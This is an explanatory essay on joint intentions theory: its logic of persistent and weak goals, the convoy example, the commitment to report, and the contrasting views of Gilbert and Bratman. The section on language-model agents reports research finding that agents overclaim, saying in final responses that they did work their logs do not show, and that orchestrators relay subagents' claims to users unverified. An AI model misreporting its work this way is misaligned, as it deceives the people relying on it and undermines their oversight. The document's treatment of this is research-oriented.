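# Joint intentions theory and teamwork models, from symbolic agents to language-model agents

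## Agents, teams and what members must believe about one another

Joint intentions theory describes what it takes for several agents to act as a team. It belongs to the philosophy of action and to artificial intelligence, where an "agent" is anything that perceives, chooses and acts, such as a person, a robot or a program. The computer scientists Levesque, Cohen and Nunes set out the theory in *On Acting Together* in 1990.

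The theory's best-known consequence is that a member who learns before the others that the team's shared goal has ended gives up the goal but takes on a commitment to making this known to the whole team. A goal can end because the team achieves it, because it becomes impossible or because the reason for it lapses, and one member often finds out first. In the 1990s engineers wrote this reporting commitment into software, including GRATE*, a system for managing an electricity network, and STEAM, which ran teams of simulated helicopters and soccer players. The problem has since returned with agents built on language models. People give these agents long jobs to do unsupervised, and the agents sometimes leave part of a job undone without telling anyone.

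### Traffic and convoys

Drivers in ordinary traffic move at the same time and coordinate by obeying the same signs and mostly keeping out of each other's way, but nobody would call them a team. If a few of them agree to travel somewhere in convoy, however, the group appears, as Levesque and colleagues put it, to act as a single agent with beliefs, goals and intentions of its own.

A convoy and a line of cars that happen to be going the same way might look identical to an observer. The difference becomes clear when something goes wrong. Suppose driver A leads driver B until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part for as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. The philosophers Tuomela and Miller, and separately the computer scientists Grosz and Sidner, proposed definitions of joint intention close to this.

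Now A realises that he doesn't know where B lives after all. He can no longer intend to lead B there, so he drops the intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away and leaving B confused. Alternatively, B may work out where he is and consider the goal met. He may then pull over, whatever A thinks. In both cases the convoy breaks up even though neither driver has broken his word, because each kept his intention until he believed the goal was impossible or already achieved.

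People expect more than this from a convoy. They expect A to signal when it is time to set off, and to avoid any manoeuvre that B could not follow. They expect both drivers to try to keep each other in sight, and B to signal once he knows the way. Until then, A should assume that B is still behind him. Real drivers do not negotiate these points one by one. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of acting together that would imply this behaviour.

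Watching and signalling to teammates takes effort. Nobody can play tennis or perform a duet alone, but many team activities could be done by one agent. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) suggests that agents accept the overhead of doing these jointly because they expect to share the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how burdensome messages are and how harmful misunderstandings are, neither of which the theory specifies.

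### Belief, goal and intention

The theory builds team commitment from concepts that researchers had already developed for single agents. Planning research in the 1980s had run into a practical difficulty because the world can change while a robot is acting. A program could compute a sequence of actions that led from a description of the world to a goal, but a robot in a real building also needs a policy for when to stick to its plan and when to reconsider.

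One response was to give the machine explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) describes a mobile robot whose control program could manipulate and reason about its representations of all three. The philosophical backing came from Michael Bratman. As summarised in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), Bratman held that intentions have a separate role in practical reasoning, as partial plans that the agent has committed itself to carrying out. Many philosophers had treated an intention as a mixture of belief and desire.

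This tradition uses "belief" and "goal" more narrowly than everyday speech does. A belief is whatever the agent takes to be true, and it may be false or incomplete. A goal is something the agent has chosen to pursue. The formal theory requires an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and with what the agent believes, although a person can want incompatible things. This is why A had to give up the goal of leading B home once he believed he could not do it.

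A goal becomes a commitment when the agent will not drop it too easily. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque analysed commitment through the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. A robot that has to get a spare part onto a workbench has a persistent goal if it believes the part is not yet there, wants it to be there, and will go on wanting this until it believes either that the part has arrived or that it never will. If the agent may drop the goal only under those two conditions, its commitment is called fanatical. The more useful kind of commitment also lets the agent drop the goal when its reason for having it no longer holds. For example, the robot may stop if someone cancels the repair that needed the part.

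An intention is a persistent goal to have performed an action while believing throughout that one was performing it. The belief condition matters because goals can be met by luck. If a robot has the goal of getting a part onto the bench and a colleague puts it there, the goal is met, but the robot has not carried out an intention to fetch the part. Levesque and colleagues mention an inferior alternative to intending, in which an agent acts at random and occasionally checks whether the goal has been met. The analysis must also distinguish intentions from their foreseen side effects. Someone who intends to see the dentist and expects it to hurt does not intend the pain.

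These definitions assume highly idealised agents that never hold inconsistent beliefs and always know what they themselves believe and want. The definitions also specify what a commitment is but not how a program could form or check one, and the 1990 paper on joint action explicitly set computational systems aside. Engineers who later used the theory had to supply those procedures themselves.

### Mutual belief

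A single agent that discovers its goal is impossible knows enough to stop, but in a team one member may know this while another does not. Even matching beliefs are not enough, because members also need some idea of what the others believe. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but if Ken has no idea what Maggy believes, he has little reason to count on her turning up.

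Team members need mutual belief. Between two members, this means that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, believes that the other believes that he or she believes it, and so on without end. People make an effort to establish the higher levels in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown. He knows that he was at fault, and when the guest glares at him, he also knows that she knows, which is the second level. But she may not yet realise that he accepts the blame, so he says, "I'm sorry. It was my fault." Now he knows that she knows that he knows, which is the third level.

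The guest already knew whose fault it was, so the apology changed only what each of them could take for granted about the other. If each can also work out what the other will infer from the words, a fourth level follows (she knows that he knows that she knows that he knows), and extending the same argument gives the levels above it. They don't have to think through an infinite series of levels, because one statement made openly to both lets them work out any level they need.

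The convoy example shows what happens without such statements. A and B start out with mutual belief in each other's intentions, but nothing renews it as circumstances change. A makes a turn, and B wrongly concludes that A can no longer lead him. B stops with engine trouble, and A concludes that B now knows the way and drives on. Even if both would avoid these mistakes, and A would in fact stop if B did, B may not realise this and may keep driving a failing car for fear that A will misread him if he pulls over. Similar doubts can recur at every higher level of belief about the other's beliefs, though neither driver has been inconsiderate. "Individual intentions do not a convoy make," Levesque and colleagues conclude. They interpret conversational phrases such as "OK", "uh-huh" and "go on" as attempts to establish mutual belief and maintain it during a shared activity.

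In work on joint intentions, "mutual belief" means the endless series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the endless series for knowledge "common knowledge", and uses "mutual knowledge" for the first level only, where everyone knows a thing but may know nothing about what the others know. Because mutual belief is belief and not knowledge, a team can mutually believe something false. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether real agents ever reach the full series, and some have proposed weaker, approximate versions for cases where the strict one seems unattainable.

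### Language-model agents

A language model is a program that continues text. On its own it can answer a question, but it cannot open a file or book a flight. It can do these things through the software around it, called the harness, which gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model writes an answer with no further request. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account by the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

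That account also describes a common way of dividing work. A lead agent, or orchestrator, analyses the user's question, chooses a strategy and creates several subagents that search in parallel. The orchestrator then combines their findings and decides whether to request more. Anthropic's example is a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A single agent searching sequentially failed to find the answer, while an orchestrator that split the list among subagents succeeded. By Anthropic's own figures, such systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chat.

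This kind of delegation depends on how the orchestrator briefs its subagents. Anthropic's engineers at first let the orchestrator issue short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers remedied this by giving every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

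The reporting problem depends more on what each party can see of the other. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a subagent normally starts without a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, and the orchestrator passes it only the text of its instructions. The subagent may then open dozens of files, but only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. Its tool calls and their results do not, and the harness stores its transcript in a separate file. This design usefully keeps the orchestrator's working text short. But it also means that almost everything a subagent discovers is private until the subagent reports it, whereas Driver A could look in his mirror.

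The orchestrator reports to the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agents act. In the simplest case this is the user who typed the request. News that a piece of work is unfinished may therefore have to pass through two reports, from subagent to orchestrator and from orchestrator to principal, and it can be lost in either. Anthropic has acknowledged in its documentation that one of its models, Claude Opus 5, "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted in Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*).

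### The log and the final response

When an agent finishes, it leaves two accounts of what it did. The model writes the final response, which the principal reads, and the harness automatically logs each tool call and its result. Nothing forces the response to agree with the log, so an agent can write that it reviewed every file in a folder when some of those files don't appear in the log.

Smyth and colleagues call this overclaiming, and they found it in all twelve models they tested. Eight of those models ran in the harnesses their makers sell, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the mismatch is not limited to laboratory software.

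The log also has limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that finishes by announcing it has booked a flight. Whether the customer has a seat depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, which nothing the agent says can establish. The log can record the agent's booking request and the reply it received, but not what the agent believed.

This last point is the largest difference from the older research. The builders of a 1980s robot could look up its beliefs and intentions because they had stored them as separate items of data, whereas a language model has no such list. Smyth and colleagues therefore chose a test that compares the agent's statements with its recorded actions and requires no inference about intent. Joint intentions theory is stated in terms of what members believe and want, so applying it to language-model agents means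 either attributing beliefs to them on indirect evidence or restating the theory's requirements in terms of what they do and say.

The older models are still worth examining because they remain the most explicit attempt to say what a team member owes the others when it learns that the work is over. One question is what they got right, especially whether a general commitment to report holds a team together better than a fixed list of signals. Another is where they failed, since they assume consistent reasoners and the theory on its own does not account for the drawbacks of sending a message. The hardest question is what carries over to agents whose beliefs nobody can look up, and whose principal may be waiting for a result without being a member of the team.

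## Two cars in convoy: how the theory derives the commitment to report

The convoy in the previous section broke up because nothing kept the two drivers' beliefs aligned once they were on the road. Levesque and colleagues attribute this to private discovery. Either driver might learn that the journey was over, or be thought to have learned it, without the other knowing.

An obvious repair is to require the drivers to keep mutually believing in each other's intentions until they mutually believe that the journey is over. In his lecture slides, the computer scientist Peter Stone asks why the original proposal is too weak and the repaired one too strong. The convoy shows why the original is too weak. The repaired version has a logical fault, which Henry Kautz pointed out to Levesque and colleagues, and their way of avoiding it produces the commitment to report.

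### Persistent goals in symbols

The 1990 paper uses a logic with operators for belief, goals and time. (BEL x p) means agent x believes the statement p, (GOAL x p) means x has p as a goal, and (MB x y p) means x and y mutually believe p. ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "implies". For time, ◇p means p is true now or at some later time, and □p means p is true from now on.

The combination □¬p, "p is false from now on", does duty for "p is impossible". This is broader than the everyday sense, because it covers anything that will in fact never happen. Lastly, (UNTIL c s) means that s stays true until c becomes true. A persistent goal then looks like this:

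```
(PGOAL x p q)  =  (BEL x ¬p)
                ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)
                ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)]
                         (GOAL x ◇p))
```

The first two lines describe the present. The UNTIL clause turns the goal into a commitment because it is a claim about the future. It lists the three beliefs that would release x from the goal.

Here q is x's reason for having the goal. If an agent pursues p only as a step towards a larger goal, that larger goal can be its q, and giving it up releases the agent from p. Levesque and colleagues concede that a changing set of priorities, in which one goal could give way to a more important one, would be better than a single fixed reason, but they don't develop the idea.

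### Why the first joint version fails

To define a joint persistent goal, Levesque and colleagues first treated the team as one large agent. They took the individual definition and replaced belief with mutual belief, and the agent's goal with a mutual goal, (MG x y p), which means that x and y mutually believe that both want p to come true.

```
First attempt:
(JPG x y p q)  =  (MB x y ¬p)
                ∧ (MG x y p)
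                ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)]
                         (MG x y p))
```

Suppose that A alone comes to believe that p is impossible. His goals must fit his beliefs, so he stops wanting p. He knows he has stopped, so he no longer believes that both drivers want p, and the mutual goal ends. But the UNTIL clause requires the mutual goal to last until the drivers mutually believe that p has come true, that it never will, or that the reason for it no longer holds. B has heard nothing, so they have no such mutual belief, and the clause is false. Because the clause is a claim about the future, it was already false when the drivers set out, so they never had a joint persistent goal.

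Kautz observed that the first attempt works only for teams in which no member can learn the goal's outcome before the others do.

Levesque and colleagues require the members to reach mutual belief about the goal's status before anyone is free of the commitment, so whoever first learns that the status has changed has to tell the others. They reject letting members drop the goal as soon as they stop mutually believing that it is achievable, because any doubt about a partner would then dissolve the agreement, which is how the convoy failed.

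### The weak goal

The solution was to lower what members may assume about one another. Under the first attempt, B had to be able to assume that A still wanted p. Under the revised definition, B may assume only that A has p as a weak goal:

```
(WG x y p)  =  [¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)]
             ∨ [(BEL x p)   ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p))]
             ∨ [(BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))]
```

The definition has three cases, and only one can apply at a time. Either x still wants p, or x believes that p has come true and wants x and y to mutually believe this, or x believes that p never will come true and wants them to mutually believe that. A weak mutual goal, (WMG x y p), is the mutual belief that each has p as a weak goal relative to the other. The final definition of a joint persistent goal differs from the first attempt only in the last line:

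```
(JPG x y p q)  =  (MB x y ¬p)
                ∧ (MG x y p)
                ∧ (UNTIL [any of the same three mutual beliefs]
                         (WMG x y p))
```

At the start, both drivers must still really want p, since the second line has not changed. After that, the first case of the weak goal applies to A while he knows the way, and the third applies once he has lost it. B can't tell which case applies, but his belief that one of them does remains true throughout the journey, so Kautz's problem does not arise.

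The 1990 definition of a weak goal has no case for a goal that has become irrelevant. If A is leading B home so that B can let in a plumber, and the plumber phones B to cancel, the trip is neither complete nor impossible. Read literally, the definition leaves B in its first case, where he must still want to be led home. A single agent could drop the goal once the reason for it had lapsed. Mutual belief that the reason had lapsed would release both A and B, but the definition does not give B the goal of bringing about that belief.

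Later versions closed this gap. Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996) includes a fourth case, in which x believes that q is false and wants x and y to mutually believe it. Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) also covers irrelevance, according to Hoffman's *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork* (2003), which lists success, unachievability and irrelevance as things that members must be able to communicate.

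### What follows from the definition

Levesque and colleagues derive five theorems. The first is a check that the joint notion extends the individual one. If x and y are the same agent, a joint persistent goal is just a persistent goal:

```
Theorem 1:   (JPG x x p)  ≡  (PGOAL x p)
```

The second theorem is that a joint persistent goal gives each member an individual one:

```
Theorem 2:   (JPG x y p)  →  (PGOAL x p) ∧ (PGOAL y p)
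```

At any later moment when x believes neither that p has come true nor that it never will, x and y cannot mutually believe either of these things, so x must still have p as a weak goal. Both reporting cases of a weak goal require x to hold one of these beliefs, so only the first case is left, in which x wants p.

This answers a puzzle that the philosopher John Searle had raised. He held that a joint intention is more than the sum of individual intentions, but only individuals can act, so it was unclear where their individual intentions came from. On the 1990 account, they follow from the joint commitment. The account also implies that x may give up p only after reaching a view about p itself, not merely because he suspects that y has given it up or that y suspects him of doing so.

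The third theorem concerns a member who privately concludes that the goal is impossible:

```
Theorem 3:   (JPG x y p) ∧ …  →
             (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p)]
                    [((BEL x □¬p) ∧ ¬(MB x y □¬p))
                        →  (PGOAL x (MB x y □¬p))])
```

When x reaches this conclusion, he must drop p, which ends both the mutual goal and the joint persistent goal. Levesque and colleagues think this is right, because it would be odd to call two agents jointly committed to something that one of them has given up. But the UNTIL clause was true when the commitment began, and it constrains what happens until the members reach mutual belief. They have not reached it yet, so x must still have p as a weak goal. Since he believes that p will never be true, only the third case applies, in which he wants himself and y to mutually believe that p is impossible. He must keep this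 goal until they do, which makes it a persistent goal.

The commitment to report therefore continues after the joint commitment that produced it has ended. Theorem 4 gives the same result for success. If x privately believes that p has come true, he has a persistent goal that x and y mutually believe p.

Theorem 5 applies this to the convoy. Levesque and colleagues write the convoy as a loop: while B does not know his way home, A leads and B follows. The loop has just ended in exactly those situations where B knows the way (it may end before it starts, if he knew all along). So B's learning the way and the convoy's being complete are the same event, and Theorem 4 applies. If B comes to know the way and the two drivers do not yet mutually believe that he does, then B has this goal:

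```
(PGOAL B (MB A B (know-way B)))
```

He can't just turn off and drive home. He has to signal, or do something else with the same effect. The table shows one such run step by step.

| Moment | Driver A | Driver B | Joint commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before B recognises the road | Believes that B does not know the way. Wants to lead him until he does, and believes that B wants this too. | Believes that he does not know the way. Wants to follow A until he does, and believes that A wants this too. | In force |
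| After B recognises the road | Has the same beliefs and wants as before. May assume only that B is still following or is trying to tell him otherwise. | Believes that he knows the way. No longer wants A to lead him, but wants both of them to mutually believe that he knows it. | Over, though B still has the reporting commitment |
| After B flashes his lights and A waves back | Mutually believes with B that B knows the way. Wants nothing more from the convoy. | Mutually believes with A that he knows the way. Wants nothing more from the convoy. | Over, with nothing outstanding |

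In the middle row, A is wrong about the state of the convoy, because B no longer needs to be led. A is still right that B has the convoy as a weak goal, and that is enough for A to carry on leading sensibly.

Levesque and colleagues draw two practical consequences. First, meeting the agreed goal is not enough to satisfy a contract, because each party must be prepared to show the other that the goal has been met. They think this is why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables, and why a contract that required someone merely to think about something would be strange. Second, members can keep working after they lose track of each other. B does not have to keep checking that A is still trying, because A is committed to the goal and, if A stops pursuing it, to telling B.

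Hoffman found the method's formulations too far from any real implementation and could not see how the ideas went beyond what ordinary people already understand by acting together. The second complaint has some force, since everyone knows that a driver should signal before leaving a convoy. But the first attempt at a definition also looked like common sense, and it took a formal argument to show that the definition ruled out almost every real team. As for implementation, Smith and Cohen describe the formulas as a specification for designers, which the agents are not supposed to manipulate.

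### Joint intention

A joint persistent goal can be for any state of affairs. A joint intention is a joint commitment to have done an action together while mutually believing, from start to finish, that they were doing it:

```
S             =  (UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a)))
(JI x y a q)  =  (JPG x y (DONE x y S?;a) q)
```

The action is a. S is the condition that x and y mutually believe that they are doing a until they have done it, and S?;a means doing a with S true at the start. The action usually has parts, some for x and some for y. Since each is committed to the whole action, neither will deliberately make the other's part impossible. If x has done its part and sees that y is struggling, x will want to do its own part again to get the whole action right.

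Each member's commitment to his own part depends on the others doing theirs. Lifting one end of a piano is useless if nobody lifts the other. In the "coordinated attack" problem, a standard puzzle in computer science, two forces must attack together, and attacking alone is worse than not attacking. A member who learns that his partner cannot do her part may therefore refuse to do his, even if he still could.

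Because members must maintain mutual belief throughout the action, they have a reason to communicate before anything has gone wrong. Levesque and colleagues expect a signal such as "Ready" at the start, signals to hand over when people take turns, and occasional reassurance so that the initial mutual belief doesn't fade. *Confirmations and Joint Action* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) applied this to spoken dialogue. In an experiment where people did simple tasks by conversation, speakers constantly confirmed things to each other. Cohen and Levesque argued that existing plan-based theories of discourse could not explain this by themselves, and they derived the confirmations from a joint intention to get the task done.

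### How agents enter a commitment and leave it

The 1990 paper starts from a team that already exists. Smith and Cohen asked which messages would create one. They were designing a language for software agents and, to give its basic messages exact meanings, defined each one by its effect on the sender's and receiver's commitments.

The theory treats every message as an attempt, in which the sender has an ultimate goal and intends to achieve at least a minimum result. Someone who asks a colleague to open a door wants the door open, but he intends her at least to understand that he has asked. He is free to give up if she refuses, but if he thinks she did not hear, he is committed to asking again.

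Their main tool is the persistent weak achievement goal. As Tambe points out in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, "weak achievement goal" is a new name for the 1990 weak goal. The persistent version has the same cases, but in each one the agent has a persistent goal rather than just a goal. The agent is committed to achieving p or, if it believes that p has terminated, to making that mutually believed.

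Suppose B asks A to lead him home. By asking, B makes it known that he has a persistent weak achievement goal that A should lead him. This already obliges B to tell A if he remembers the way or decides to take a taxi before A answers. A has no obligations yet, and Smith and Cohen note that B is spending effort on a team that may never exist. They consider this reasonable because B can expect an answer.

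If A confirms, he takes on a matching commitment, and his reason for it (the q in the definition) is B's commitment. Smith and Cohen prove that a request followed by a confirmation gives the two agents a joint persistent goal. Because A's commitment depends on B's, B can release A by withdrawing the request. If A refuses, he asserts that he will never have the commitment, and B no longer owes A anything. B may still want to get home and can look for another guide. Tambe describes the exchange in a larger team, where all the members must confirm and a single refusal prevents the joint commitment from forming.

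Ending the commitment also takes two messages. Suppose A tells B that they have arrived, and B believes him. Both can drop the goal of getting B home, but each is still committed to making the arrival mutually believed. If B replies that he agrees, they have mutual belief and the team can disband. If B instead replies that this is not his street, the joint commitment is still in force.

*Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 1998) shows how much weaker an arrangement can be without these commitments. A bystander sees a woman loaded with parcels struggling with a door and says "Let me help you". The paper defines this kind of offer as a persistent goal to open the door for as long as he believes she wants it open. If he comes to believe that she doesn't, he can stop without telling her. He also doesn't have to tell her when he has succeeded,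 and she doesn't have to tell him if she changes her mind.

This hardly matters for a door, since she can see whether it is open. Smith and colleagues call such a commitment fragile and think agents should avoid it for anything that takes much time or many resources. They find a similar weakness in the request defined by FIPA, a body that set standards for software agents. An agent that makes a FIPA request and then drops the intention behind it has no obligation to tell the agent it asked.

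### What the proofs assume

The ellipsis in Theorem 3 stands for a condition that x will not change his mind about the impossibility of p. In the simplest version, once x believes that p is impossible, he never stops believing it. Without some such condition, the result fails. If A decides that he is lost and then spots a familiar church, he no longer believes that the goal is impossible. He therefore stops wanting B to believe it and returns to the first case of the weak goal, where he must go on leading.

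A related difficulty is that a goal can come true and then become false again, as when someone shuts a door and the wind blows it open. Levesque and colleagues remark that, more accurately, the member's goal should be to make it mutually believed that p had been true.

They also assume that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief eventually. This excludes the case in which a member finds out both that the goal is impossible and that he cannot tell anyone, for instance because a channel has failed. They acknowledge this case but do not deal with it.

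According to a footnote, the members could define q so that it becomes false if they reach an irresolvable disagreement or on an agreed expiry date. Mutual belief that q was false would then end the commitment, whatever had happened to p. This still requires mutual belief, so it helps little with disagreements when the members cannot talk. An expiry date is more useful. If both drivers agreed at the start to give up at six o'clock, and both can rely on their clocks, neither has to send a message at six.

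The definitions don't require a member's belief to be correct. If A sincerely but wrongly tells B that they have arrived, and B believes him and says so, their joint commitment ends even though they are on the wrong street. The reporting commitment ensures that the members come to agree about the goal, but what they agree on may be false.

### Whether it is rational to carry on under suspicion

Under this definition, a member must keep working on the goal even if he believes that his partner is on the way to tell him to stop. Levesque and colleagues call this perhaps counterintuitive, but they argue that it is rational. He can rely on his partner to tell him eventually, so any wasted effort will end, and the joint effort would collapse if members quit at the first doubt. They compare this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each choose what is best for themselves both end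 up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The first reason gets weaker the longer "eventually" takes. Suppose B thinks that there is a one in ten chance that A is lost, that following a lost driver would waste five minutes before A signalled, and that leaving the convoy when A knows the way would waste an hour. B then loses half a minute on average by carrying on and 54 minutes by leaving. If B instead expected A to take ten hours to signal, the average loss from carrying on would rise to an hour, and B would do better to leave. These figures are invented, but the theory could not use real ones either, because its operator ◇ puts no limit on the delay and its definitions don't include losses.

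The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma only partly supports Levesque and colleagues' argument. In that game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If B were in that situation, he would have a reason to want both drivers to be committed, but also a reason to break his own commitment. The convoy seems closer to a game in which each driver does best to carry on if the other does too. In that game, the assurance that A will keep going, or will say so if he can't, makes it rational for B to stay.

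This assurance survives some kinds of doubt. B may suspect that A has lost the way and is about to signal, because the weak goal allows for that. But B cannot suspect that A has given up and will say nothing, because he would then no longer believe that A has even a weak goal. The commitment also cannot begin if either driver doubts that the other shares the goal. Levesque and colleagues add that it fails even if one party merely believes that the other believes him to be suspicious. They apply this to international treaties, which usually depend on verification to calm suspicions when they arise. On their account, a treaty between parties who distrust each other is like the failed convoy and will not hold up when things become difficult.

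### Insincere partners and broken commitments

Levesque and colleagues admit that the theory provides no way to avoid deception or to recognise true commitment. They claim only that it defines precisely what one would be trying to recognise. Smith and Cohen assume that any agent that wants another to believe something also wants the other to know it. Since only true things can be known, no agent ever wants to plant a false belief. This assumption rules out lies but allows honest mistakes, and the proof that a request commits the agent who makes it depends on the assumption.

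Without the assumption that speakers are sincere, an observer would have little evidence of what they intend. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues note in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* that definitions of this sort refer to an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that there is in general no way to attribute these to agents. If A confirms that he will lead B home but secretly plans to lose him on the way, he uses the same words as a sincere driver would. B can be certain that A has confirmed, but not that A is sincere, which the theorem requires.

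A partner who is sincere at first and later changes his mind is even harder for the theory to describe. Suppose A sets out in good faith, gets bored after ten miles and drives off without signalling, although he still knows the way. He has neither kept the goal nor tried to tell B anything, so he no longer has even a weak goal. The UNTIL clause is therefore false, and it was false from the start, by the same reasoning that ruled out the first attempt at a definition.

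Smith and Cohen concede this in a footnote. They would like to say that such an agent has violated the joint commitment, but under their model there was no joint commitment to begin with, and they describe the problem as a subject of their continuing research. So B, left behind at a junction, has no grounds in the theory for complaining that A broke a joint commitment, because under the theory they never had one.

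## Two people walking together: rival accounts of why a partner must report

Under the definitions in the previous section, a driver who gets bored and leaves the convoy without signalling has not broken a joint commitment, because leaving this way shows that he never had one. His partner would be unlikely to accept this. In *Walking Together*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990) used a smaller case, two people out for a walk, to ask what kind of complaint the partner has.

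In Gilbert's version in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank when José suddenly stops. Marta has the standing to demand an explanation and tell him off, but it is not obvious that a bystander does. Suppose José then turns down a side street without a word, either because he has just read on his phone that the bank is shut or because he has lost interest. Marta walks on for a while before she notices that she is alone.

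### A missing attitude

According to joint intentions theory, the fault is in José's goals. If he has read that the bank is shut, a team member would have a persistent goal of making this mutually believed, and José seems not to have it. If he has lost interest, he has dropped a goal that a team member would have kept. In both cases, he doesn't fit Cohen and Levesque's description of a team member, but it doesn't follow that he owes Marta anything, just as someone who gives up a private resolution doesn't owe anyone an apology.

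Gilbert argued in 1990 that facts of this kind never create an obligation. In her example, Sue is out walking when Jack, whom she would like to get to know, falls in beside her. Each wants to go on walking with the other, but they are not yet walking together, since neither knows what the other wants. Gilbert then supposes that these goals are common knowledge, and finally that Sue and Jack have told each other about them. If Jack now draws ahead, Sue has good evidence that he will slow down, and she may think him foolish if he doesn't, but she is not entitled to rebuke him. She is entitled to expect him to wait only in the sense that her evidence supports that prediction.

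A joint persistent goal is stronger than what Jack and Sue have here, because it also specifies when each may stop. This makes each of them more predictable, but it does not seem to make either answerable to the other. Gilbert (2009) points out in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that a person can cancel a personal intention simply by changing his mind. Under Cohen and Levesque's definitions, such a change of mind is not a breach, as in the case of the bored driver.

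### What Marta is owed

Gilbert's answer is that José owed it to Marta to keep walking. On her account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", meaning that their separate actions should together imitate, as far as possible, those of a single person with that intention. The commitment begins when each has openly shown readiness for it and both know this. "Shall we go to the bank?" followed by "Sure" would be enough. Cohen and Levesque also use the term "joint commitment", but for a pattern of beliefs and goals, whereas Gilbert means a constraint on what the two people ought to do, which can remain even after they no longer want to do it.

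The debt comes from having made the commitment together. Marta and José jointly determined how each of them ought to act, so each has standing to rebuke the other for acting otherwise. Gilbert takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that to demand an action is to demand something that is already, in some sense, one's own. A robber with a gun can tell people to hand over their money and will probably get it, but he has no standing to demand it. Standing is different from justification. Someone with standing to rebuke a partner would usually be wrong to do so if the rebuke would make the partner seriously ill.

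On this account, a partner must do more than report. In a second version of the walk to the bank, José tells Marta, "I'm going back home". She now knows what he is doing, but Gilbert thinks she may well feel that he is out of line, because he should have obtained her agreement first. Notice matters on this view partly because Marta can't agree to something she hasn't heard about. By contrast, someone who cannot go on will probably just say so, and the natural response is to accept it. Gilbert observes that this makes "I can't" a powerful thing to say, whether or not it is true.

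José's reason for leaving affects what he must do. If he can't go on, it is normally enough to tell Marta, and much the same is presumably true if the bank is shut. If he has merely lost interest, he has to ask her whether he may leave. Joint intentions theory includes a duty to tell but not a duty to ask.

The two accounts also disagree about when the shared undertaking ends. In Gilbert's example, two hikers, Ned and Olive, plan to climb to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realises that the whole climb will be too much for him and decides to go only half way, but he thinks it best not to tell Olive until they get there. When a passer-by asks Olive how far they are going, she says that they intend to hike to the top. Gilbert holds that her answer is true, because Ned cannot cancel their intention alone. In joint intentions theory, once Ned privately concludes that he cannot reach the top,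 only his commitment to tell Olive remains. That commitment has no deadline, so he may wait until they are half way up.

Many philosophers think that Gilbert requires too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* reports the objection that people can sometimes withdraw from a joint activity without their partners' consent. It also describes a weaker proposal by the philosopher Abraham Roth, who keeps the idea that Jack's commitment is to Sue in particular but suggests that each participant might have the authority to revise or drop the shared intention when circumstances change. The others would have to go along unless they thought there had been a mistake. Under this rule, José could call off the walk by telling Marta that the bank was shut, which is close to what joint intentions theory expects of him. The entry also raises the doubt that Gilbert's joint commitment,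 which she treats as basic, may only redescribe the obligations it is supposed to explain.

### Singing with no obligations

Michael Bratman thinks that people can act together without having obligations to each other. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, adds a Stranger to Gilbert's walk, who goes down Fifth Avenue beside the pair at roughly their pace without bumping into them. The pair differ from the Stranger because they share an intention, which Bratman constructs from ordinary personal intentions without including any obligation. Each intends that they walk together, and that they do so because of both their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together. All of this is common knowledge between them.

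Bratman's counterexample to Gilbert is a pair of fans of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest. They sing together after each has told the other "no obligations". If one stopped mid-song, the other might be justifiably surprised, but Bratman distinguishes falsifying an expectation from violating an entitlement. He also relays a comparison with "employment at will", the American legal doctrine that lets either side end a job at any time.

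Gilbert's reply concerns an earlier example of Bratman's, in which two people singing a duet each reserve the right to change their minds. She accepts that the singers share an intention. She therefore thinks they have the usual obligations, but have also made a side agreement that each may act as if those obligations did not exist.

This reply is weak because it could deal with almost any counterexample in the same way. Bratman and Gilbert expect the same behaviour from the singers, so the example can't settle the argument. They disagree about people who have said nothing either way. Gilbert holds that such people have obligations unless they agree otherwise, while Bratman holds that anyone who asserts an obligation has to show what grounds it.

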